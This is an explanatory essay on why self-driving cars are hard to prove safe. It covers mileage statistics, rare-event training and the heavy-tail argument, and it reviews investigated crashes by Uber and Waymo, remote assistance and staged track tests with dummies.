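That test is the easiest of Kalra and Paddock's three, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. Showing that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, would take even longer. The last column of the table is new, and uses the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports.

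| What the driving must show | Miles | 100 test cars, day and night | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries no higher than 77 per 100 million miles, with none seen | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1 week |
| Deaths no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, with none seen | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Death rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
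| Death rate 20 per cent below human drivers' | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". For injuries, that conclusion no longer holds. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where average drivers would have had about 58, and chance cannot explain a gap of that size. The company gathered this evidence by putting the cars into service. This roughly matches RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), which said it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road.

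For deaths the conclusion mostly stands. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, about a week's driving short of the 275 million threshold. But that threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. Average drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just have been convincing. With one death the threshold rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Even a car 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

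Koopman now considers the RAND calculation dated, and points out in a December 2025 mailing-list message (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update or change in the environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. In terms of the sum, an update changes the p's, and a new city or season changes the e's. Taken strictly, this objection would leave a company that updates its software weekly with only a week of evidence, which is too little to measure deaths. That seems too severe, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving as it was, but the objection still means that 271 million miles is an upper limit on the relevant evidence.

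He adds that the human rate varies greatly and is hard to determine. Kalra and Paddock had noticed part of this problem, which was that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

### The curse of rarity

The rarity of dangerous situations makes self-driving cars harder to train as well as to test. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) traces this to the way neural networks learn.

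A network learns by changing its parameters to improve a score averaged over many samples of driving. At each step, the training program estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to move the parameters, by averaging the contributions, X, of n samples. Liu and Feng divide the samples into two groups. The contributions of normal samples, such as uneventful motorway driving, average to zero. The whole signal comes from critical samples, such as near misses, which make up a share ρ of the data. This share may be as small as one in a million.

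There are then two ways to estimate the gradient. The program can average every sample as it stands, or it can first set the normal samples to zero. Liu and Feng's theorem has three parts:

1. Both methods give the right answer on average.
2. The first method is never less noisy than the second.
3. Under one further assumption, the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second.

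The proof of the third part is short. Write μ for the true gradient, and σ₁² and σ₂² for the variance per sample of the two methods. The second method keeps only critical samples, so σ₂² equals the average of X² over those samples, counting all others as zero, minus μ². The assumption is that this average equals ρ times the average of X² over all samples, E[X²]. It follows that

σ₂² = ρE[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[X²] − μ²) = ρσ₁²,

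where the inequality holds because ρ is at most 1. If ρ is one in a million, ordinary driving makes the variance a million times larger and the typical error, its square root, a thousand times larger. The estimated gradient may then point in the wrong direction.

The assumption means that X² is no larger on average in critical samples than in normal ones, so an empty road changes the parameters at least as much as a near miss does. Liu and Feng defend it on the grounds that a network starts with random parameters, which makes it plausible "particularly at the beginning of the learning process". It is much less plausible later, because a network that already drives well on an empty road should get only small corrections from it. If those corrections were exactly zero, the two methods would give the same answer. The factor of a million is therefore a poor guide to the amount of noise in a mature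 system.

Setting the normal samples to zero also does not fix the shortage of critical ones, since a batch of a million samples would still contain about one. With plain sampling, measuring an event of probability p to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(pε²) samples (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). For a one-in-a-million event and a 10 per cent error, that is 100 million samples. The paper instead uses importance sampling, which samples rare events more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

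Picking out the critical samples is also hard. According to Liu and Feng, the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Much of a crash recording is uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until another road user does something unexpected.

Critical moments can be rare in driving data and still occur in ordinary conditions. The 100-Car volunteers had a near-crash about every 2,600 miles, or every 55 hours of driving. If the critical part lasts five seconds, it makes up about one part in 40,000 of the recording. A danger that occurs every hour somewhere in a city can therefore make up a tiny share of the network's training data. For the same reason, the 2022 paper that Henry Liu wrote with Feng is consistent with his later work. Liu was also first author of the 2025 paper that warned against concentrating tests on rare edge cases.

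Liu and Feng wrote that self-driving cars were significantly less safe than human drivers, which no longer fits Waymo's record. The rarity of dangerous moments therefore makes learning slow and expensive, but not impossible. To get around this problem, they suggested training only on critical data, teaching the car to reason from ordinary driving as a person does after less than 100 hours of practice, or using roadside sensors to make dangerous moments less frequent.

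### The heavy tail

Even when developers find a rare failure, fixing it may achieve little. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls the simplest way to improve a car "drive/fail/fix", which means driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and carrying on. He argues that this might never make the car acceptably safe if the surprises have a heavy tail, his other name for the long tail.

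Two imaginary fleets each drive 4 million miles a week and crash once every million miles. In the first, ten kinds of situation cause all the crashes, each once every 10 million miles. In the second, 100,000 kinds each cause a crash once every 100 billion miles. Each crash reveals one cause, which engineers then fix for good. The first crash would not be enough to tell the two fleets apart. But the first fleet would find half its causes, and so halve its crash rate, in less than two weeks, while the second would need about 69 billion miles, or more than 300 years.

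Koopman, Kane and Black also argue, without the numbers, that removing many defects from a practically infinite pool does not materially improve safety. One remedy they suggest is to monitor near misses closely and fix their causes before a crash. If the second fleet had 50 revealing near misses for every crash, it would halve its crash rate in about seven years instead of 300.

Squair (2018) notes in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* that a growing fleet meets more rare events. Its crash rate per mile need not change, however. A fleet ten times larger meets ten times as many strange situations a week even if each car is as safe as before, so more news reports of odd incidents are weak evidence that the cars are getting worse.

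A commenter on *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that a large number of possible failures makes them "just numerous" and not likely. The commenter thinks that fixing problems one at a time could still produce a superhuman driver. The objection is fair because the argument depends on the total risk from rare failures. If all the rare kinds of failure together caused one crash per 100 million miles, a company could leave them all unfixed. Koopman accepts that developers don't have to catch every one. For him, the issue is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, and he thinks that is easily a decade away, if it happens at all.

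Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82 per cent below the human benchmark, so any ceiling on its safety lies well above the level of average human drivers, at least for injuries. But the figure was also 82 per cent in the company's update at about 170 million miles, and again when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million. The latest 100 million miles must therefore have been about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the miles before them. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would a record in which most of the remaining injuries come from other drivers running into the cars, which no fixes to the cars would prevent. The service was also expanding into new areas such as Atlanta, which may have kept the rate from improving.

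### Ordinary things in rare combinations

The heavy tail may consist largely of rare combinations of routine things, in which case it is compatible with the claim that dangers are routine. Suppose that a car meets a pedestrian stepping into the road every 240 miles, and that each of 20 ordinary conditions, such as darkness, rain, a double-parked van, a cyclist alongside or oncoming headlights, is present one time in ten, independently of the others. Any particular set of five conditions then coincides with the pedestrian only once in 24 million miles, which is about once every six weeks for a fleet of Waymo's size. But there are 15,504 such sets, and some combination of five or more occurs about every 5,600 miles, so the fleet would meet a complicated version of this common event about 700 times a week, and hardly ever the same version twice.

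In real traffic the conditions are not independent. Rain, darkness and heavy traffic coincide on winter evenings, while low sun and heavy rain rarely do. This makes some combinations much more common than calculated and others practically impossible, but it doesn't change the general pattern. These dependencies can also make a combination routine in one place and unknown in another. Koopman's examples include students racing across a busy road from their bus just before university classes start, and chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces. Construction zones, which routinely combine cones, workers and shifted lanes, led Waymo to pause driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

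A failure probability can be interpreted in two ways. If a car mishandles a stepping-out pedestrian once in 10,000 times, it may have a small chance of failing at any of them. Or it may handle 9,999 versions perfectly and fail every time at the remaining one, which it meets once in 2.4 million miles. The crash rate is the same in both cases. An engineer who thinks in broad categories would call the first a common danger and the second a rare one, though both involve a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. Thirty thousand encounters without a failure in Phoenix would also be weak evidence of how the car handles a version that occurs mainly in Pittsburgh.

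The claim that dangerous situations happen every day is therefore true of broad kinds of situation but mostly false of their exact versions. Which description matters more depends on whether what a car learns from one version carries over to the others. If a car brakes in time because it notices movement early and leaves itself room, that one ability covers nearly all of the 15,504 combinations, and far fewer rare cases need separate attention than that number suggests. If its failures are peculiar to each combination, each needs its own fix and Koopman's ceiling applies. Waymo's very low crash rates with pedestrians and at intersections suggest that much does carry over, since its cars cannot have practised every version.

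Statisticians have a standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, of what share of future observations will be of kinds not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 80 of a company's last 100 failures were each the only one of their kind, the estimate would be that about 80 per cent of its next failures will be new kinds. The result depends on how failures are labelled, so counting them is not enough to settle whether they are new. Almost every failure is a repeat if the label is "pedestrian steps out", but almost none is if the label also includes the light, the weather and the parked van. A better test is whether a fix for one version of a situation also prevents failures in similar versions, and the records that would show this belong to the companies.

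## Investigated failures in everyday situations

Companies hold most of the records that would show which situations their cars fail to handle, but US federal investigators can obtain some of them after a crash or a series of complaints. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident without assigning blame, and NHTSA looks for safety defects. Because investigators open a file only after something has gone wrong, the file can show that a system that had already driven a long way failed in an ordinary situation, but not how often it had handled that situation before.

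### Tempe: crossing outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's test software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The crash prompted Himmelreich's essay, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full account.

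Pedestrians were common on that road. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along a 500-foot stretch without sidewalks, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number, and not all of them will have crossed. Brick paving on the median looked like a path, though signs directed people to the crosswalk. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered this. By then Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles.

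Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its recent movement and a goal typical of its class. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the record of that object's movement and started a new one.

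The car's radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
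| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car did not brake hard then. Uber was worried about violent stops for false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a crash would take harder braking than a set limit. During the pause the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the pause had begun. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the speed of impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds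 before impact, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time. On the software, the board concluded that Uber had not managed the danger of people crossing between junctions, which "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during tests, partly because its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

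The bicycle makes it harder to say whether this was a common situation or a rare version of one. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of jaywalking, but it could still use a person's movement to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It might well have coped with someone crossing empty-handed, which would help explain how Uber's cars drove half a million miles on the loop without hitting anyone on foot. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, another vehicle had hit the test car, so there was no warning in the crash history either.

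After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it allowed for jaywalking and kept an object's movement record when it reclassified the object. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car braked in time. The crash may have required an unusual pedestrian, but the gaps in the software were general and had little to do with bicycles. Engineers could have found them by asking what happens when anyone crosses between junctions.

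### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

School buses stop on the same streets at the same times every school day, and Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped while a bus's red lights flash. The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 40 per school day, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The national survey of bus drivers found that motorists across the country also pass stopped school buses illegally.

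On 22 September 2025, a Waymo without a safety driver encountered a school bus letting students off in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and down its left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

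Waymo explained the failures in a December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, identified the fault in October, and finished installing a correction on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

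If this is right, the cars were meeting buses as often as before, but an update had made them more likely to fail when they did. This fits Koopman's warning that every update puts earlier experience in doubt. Testing each new release with a stopped bus in many arrangements might have helped, whereas more data on exotic events would not have.

The explanation may also be incomplete. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes by Waymos since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, something else caused them.

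#### Whether the fix worked

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin school district that its software updates were in place, but the district recorded its cars passing school buses five more times soon afterwards. Those five passes are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, and later passes are stronger evidence. A letter from the district listed 19 passes. According to The Robot Report, in one of them the student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. The total had reached 24 by the middle of January.

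The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company replied that its updated cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, added that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That figure may be true, but it does not show whether the cars stop for school buses.

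In early December the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and had seen "material improvement" since its software update. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that another two or three violations followed.

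Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired story about the session, with a headline ending "It Didn't Work", as evidence that retraining can fail. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network handles the task from sensor data to driving decisions. He thinks this approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering, but that when such a system learns something bad, it can be very hard to work out which data would undo it. It is unclear how much of the December data reached the cars' training, or how soon.

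Four hours of testing in a parking lot could not have shown much either way. If each of the hundred or so Waymos then in Austin encountered a stopped bus once every school day, they would have had 9,000 encounters in 90 school days, and 24 illegal passes would mean one failure in 375. A car that fails that often would complete 100 trial stops without a mistake about 77 per cent of the time. The number of encounters is a guess, but a fault that alarms a whole city can still be too rare to appear in an afternoon of testing.

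In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

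This is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. The period since then is much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage doubled between October 2025 and June 2026. If the cars drove six times as far after the fix as in the two months before it, most of the incidents would still come after the fix even if it removed 80 per cent of the failures per mile. The later incidents do show that the fix left other causes in place. The lack of citations since March is a good sign, but it doesn't rule out further incidents, since the first pass that Waymo traced to the fault drew no citation. Schools also close for the summer.

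Comparisons with human drivers are no more reliable. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, a School Transportation News blog post, compares 25 illegal passes by just over 100 Waymos with one by human drivers for every 263 vehicles in greater Austin, and concludes that Waymos illegally pass school buses 65 times as often per vehicle. But a Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, going by NHTSA's figures for the fleet, and a private car perhaps 230, so the ratio per mile is about 15. Many vehicles in greater Austin also never go near this district's buses, while the Waymos may drive mostly on streets where the buses stop. A better comparison would use the share of encounters with a stopped bus that end in an illegal pass, for both Waymos and human drivers, but neither the blog post nor Waymo's replies include it.

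#### The wrong answer on 12 January

One of the Austin passes had a different cause. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then passed it.

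The Waymo requested remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, to determine whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that had passed the bus to six. Nobody was hurt.

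Five of the six vehicles were presumably driven by people, and only the Waymo had waited. The weather was clear and the road dry. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the board's report is preliminary and names no probable cause. On the facts in that report, though, the car asked for help when it was uncertain and then acted on a wrong answer. More training on buses might have made the question unnecessary, but it would not have corrected the assistant's error.

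### Santa Monica: a child between queued cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and drove up 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran out between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The board had issued no final report by September.

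This incident almost exactly matches the standard example in arguments about everyday danger, a child emerging from between parked cars. The conditions for it occur near schools twice a day. The car's sensors and software seem to have worked. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

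A human driver going at the same speed would probably have hit her harder. If the Waymo braked at about 0.8 g, which is close to the limit on a dry road, it needed roughly 10 feet to slow from 17 mph to 6. A driver who braked just as hard but a quarter of a second later would have hit her at about 14 mph, and one who braked half a second later would not have slowed at all. Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

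But a comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph leaves out the choice of speed, which NHTSA is examining. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the car during normal drop-off hours. The agency asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in such a place. The limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph, so 17 was legal, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

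If the Waymo had been going 15 mph instead of 17, and had braked at the same point and equally hard, it would have stopped about a foot short of the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph takes less road (15² = 225) than slowing from 17 mph to 6 (17² − 6² = 253). The speeds are rounded, so a foot is within the error, but a car doing 12 mph would have had plenty of room.

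A careful parent might well have driven past that queue at 12 mph. Whether a robotaxi should do so on every street near every school is the kind of policy question Himmelreich raised. More practice at detecting children would hardly have changed the result in Santa Monica. A rule about speed beside queues of cars at drop-off time would have changed it, but would also make trips slower.

### People as the safeguard

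Koopman thinks that robotaxis cannot yet operate in general use without remote assistants, and will not for a long time. People can apply common sense to a situation that the car's training did not cover. In Senate testimony reported by School Bus Fleet, Waymo's Peña said that the company uses them when a car meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. For Koopman the arrangement is safe only if four things go right:

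1. The car has to know when to ask. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the cases they have not learned, so this is a hard technical problem.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. The live picture may not show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.
3. The assistant needs enough time, perhaps tens of seconds or more, and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
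4. Assistants will sometimes be wrong in ways the car cannot catch, so the company needs training, qualification and monitoring that keep dangerous errors rare.

In the passes that led to the recall, the car apparently did not request remote assistance. It calculated that it was obstructing the bus and moved, so no assistant had a chance to correct the decision. On 12 January the car did request assistance, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. A school bus should be an easy case for remote assistance, because a car that has already stopped can keep waiting without endangering anybody. If the safeguard can fail there, the company needs some check on the answers, such as requiring a second assistant to agree before any car passes something that looks like a school bus. Waiting would annoy the drivers behind, but the added safety would be worth the delay.

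Tempe had a similar arrangement, but with the person inside the car. The safety driver had full control of the vehicle and, if she had been looking, could have seen the woman in time. Uber had designed the car to depend on the driver in emergencies, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to react.

The Santa Monica collision does not fit Koopman's claim that every self-driving incident in the news is, in a very real sense, a failure of one of his four conditions. The girl was in front of the car for perhaps a second, too short a time for any remote assistant to do anything. The one on duty called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistance protects against confusing situations in which the car has time to stop, but many of the most common dangers, including jaywalkers and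 red-light runners, do not allow that time.

Koopman also worries about what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars blocked streets and the company suspended its service for a time, according to KQED. Each traffic light without power was a simple problem, but a team of assistants sized for an ordinary day may struggle when hundreds of cars meet such lights in the same hour.

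### Rare versions of common situations

All three cases can also be read as support for the view that rare events are the main difficulty, since the cars failed at unusual versions of ordinary things. Uber's car encountered a woman with a bicycle in the dark, and the buses may have had unfamiliar light patterns. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that its engineers took that possibility seriously.

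Waymos must have handled most stopped buses properly, so something set the failures apart. But the situations in which they failed were not very rare. Waymo attributes 12 citations in about seven weeks to one software fault, and the whole fleet would have kept repeating the error until somebody changed the software. In a long tail of failures, each would have its own cause and few would recur. The cases where Waymos passed stopped buses after the fix come closer to that pattern, since at least one was unrelated to the software fault, but nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can say how many causes there were.

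The explanation does not fit the Santa Monica case. The girl, the light and the queue of cars were all normal for a school street at half past eight. The car recognised her at once but was going slightly too fast to stop in time.

How failures are discovered also affects how rare they seem. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports, and Austin could count its 24 passes only because every bus in the district has cameras. Most crosswalks have no such cameras. If a Waymo fails to give way to someone at a crosswalk and nobody is hurt, the company may notice, but no school district will report it. The bus cases may therefore look exceptional partly because buses can record the cars that pass them.

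## Staging dangerous situations on tracks and public roads

To repeat the Santa Monica collision on the street where it happened, Waymo would have to send a child running in front of one of its cars. Cases like this are the main support for the argument's second step, that testers cannot safely stage everyday dangers on real roads. But the argument then moves to simulation and omits closed tracks, where testers can use a dummy instead of a child.

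### Limits of testing on public roads

An actor could agree to step off a kerb in front of a test car on a public road, but the people in the cars behind have not agreed to take part, and one of them may run into the test car when it brakes. Closing the street would protect them, but it would in effect turn the street into a test track.

Testers can instead wait for dangers to arise naturally. Uber's safety drivers only occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and no two of those people will have crossed at the same speed and the same distance from the car. If engineers change the software after the car responds badly, they cannot repeat the encounter on the road to see whether the change helped.

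When a safety driver takes over, engineers also can't see what the car would have done. Suppose a test car meets 1,000 people stepping into the road and the safety driver takes over 20 times. Without the driver, the car might have stopped in time for all 20 people, or it might have hit them all. Its failure probability could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, and 2 per cent is 200 times the one in 10,000 that 30,000 encounters without a failure would rule out. A careful safety driver takes over early and often, which widens the range. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy.

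Road testing also injures the people inside the cars. The technology news site TechCrunch obtained records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency for workplace safety. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that the records show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, among test drivers for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Most of the injuries she describes are whiplash, sprains and similar injuries, but some were serious. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work.

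That stop was presumably correct, but others were false alarms. Mogg (2026) writes in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025. A driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for nonexistent debris, and sudden stops when an internal fault shut down the whole driving system. Some told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

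Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. The injuries probably are rare per mile, since 24 in 20 million miles would be about one every 800,000 miles. But the drivers could not see these stops coming, whereas a person in a car on a track at least knows to expect a hard stop.

### A staged test with a child dummy

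The best-documented track tests are of automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, stages a child running out from behind parked vehicles. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the procedure, and its technical bulletin *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the distances.

1. The manufacturer predicts how the car will do in 36 versions of the test. They combine six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), with three points of impact across the front of the car, by day and by night.
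2. Euro NCAP picks five daytime and five night-time versions at random, leaving out any in which the manufacturer predicts the worst result.
3. The laboratory parks a small vehicle next to the dummy's path and a larger one behind it, about a metre to the side of the test car's path. A jointed child dummy waits out of sight on a moving platform.
4. Robots usually steer the test car and hold its speed. A run counts only if the car is no more than 1 km/h too fast and within 5 cm of its line until it reacts.
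5. The platform carries the dummy four metres to the middle of the car's path. It speeds up over the first metre and then holds 5 km/h to within 0.2 km/h. The laboratory times it so that the dummy would meet the chosen point on the car if the car did nothing. At 60 km/h, it has to set off when the car is roughly 60 metres away.
6. The run ends when the car stops, when it touches the dummy, or when the dummy has left its path.

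The speed at impact determines the score. In a 60 km/h run, a car that avoids the dummy gets full marks. It gets three-quarters for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half for up to 20, a quarter for up to 30 and nothing above that. The car passes the run if it does at least as well as the manufacturer predicted, with an allowance of 2 km/h. It can therefore hit the child dummy at 8 km/h and still pass if the manufacturer predicted an impact in that range. After a failed run, the manufacturer may pay for two more, and the car must pass both.

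The test is demanding at the higher speeds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, its camera can first see the child about 1.4 seconds before impact. At 60 km/h the car covers 23 metres in that time, and it needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.9 g. That leaves less than half a second to recognise the child and apply the brakes fully. A car with Uber's one-second pause before hard braking would probably have hit the dummy. A short track test could therefore have exposed the problem with the pause before the Tempe crash.

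The American rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires that the car not touch an adult or child mannequin in the prescribed tests, and that its braking system work at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h (45 mph). In a test for false alarms, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches and must not brake sharply.

These requirements were due to apply to cars built from September 2029. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". A campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA evidently does not regard stopping for a dummy on a clean, dry track as a solved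 problem for ordinary cars.

### What the track leaves out

A test that compares manufacturers has to be the same for all of them, so its designers remove whatever might disturb a sensor. IEEE Spectrum gives two examples of things that confused a self-driving car on real streets: a tree's shadow, and a radar reflection off a manhole cover that looked like a truck. Euro NCAP bans strong shadows and nearby manhole covers from its tests. It also requires a dry surface and no rain, and does not let the car drive towards or away from direct sun. The American tests also exclude rain, fog and low sun. For rain, dirt on the sensors and sun glare, Euro NCAP instead asks manufacturers for evidence from real driving, because it cannot schedule bad weather.

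The tests include some clutter and variation. The laboratory may change the dummy's speed or angle, or start it a quarter closer. The bulletin has 13 arrangements of street clutter for the pedestrian tests, with objects such as a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles, a lamp post and a dark SUV. Two of the arrangements include a second pedestrian dummy, which stands still.

A dummy follows a straight line at a steady speed whatever the car does, but a person who notices the car may stop, step back or run, and often looks at the driver before deciding. A track test with a dummy therefore barely tests the skill that Himmelreich thought hard for machines, which is judging whether somebody at the kerb means to cross. The car has only the dummy's position and movement to go on. The test also cannot show how the car affects people, for example whether slowing down early encourages a hesitant pedestrian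 to step out.

When a robot holds a car at 30 km/h past a row of parked vehicles, the test measures the car's reaction but not whether it would have slowed down by itself, which was the decision that mattered in Santa Monica. The hidden child in the Euro NCAP tests also always comes from the near side, while the girl in Santa Monica ran out from a queue of vehicles in the opposite lane.

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoided the speed problem by letting the car drive itself. In a small trial at Mcity, they tested a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving system, which a human driver must supervise. They first measured the car's speed on that road under the system's control, which was 20 mph, and then set the timing to match. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed outside a crosswalk. If the Tesla had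 failed to stop, it could have driven over the platforms without damaging them. The team added only a satellite positioning receiver to the car, which was used to time the platforms' movements.

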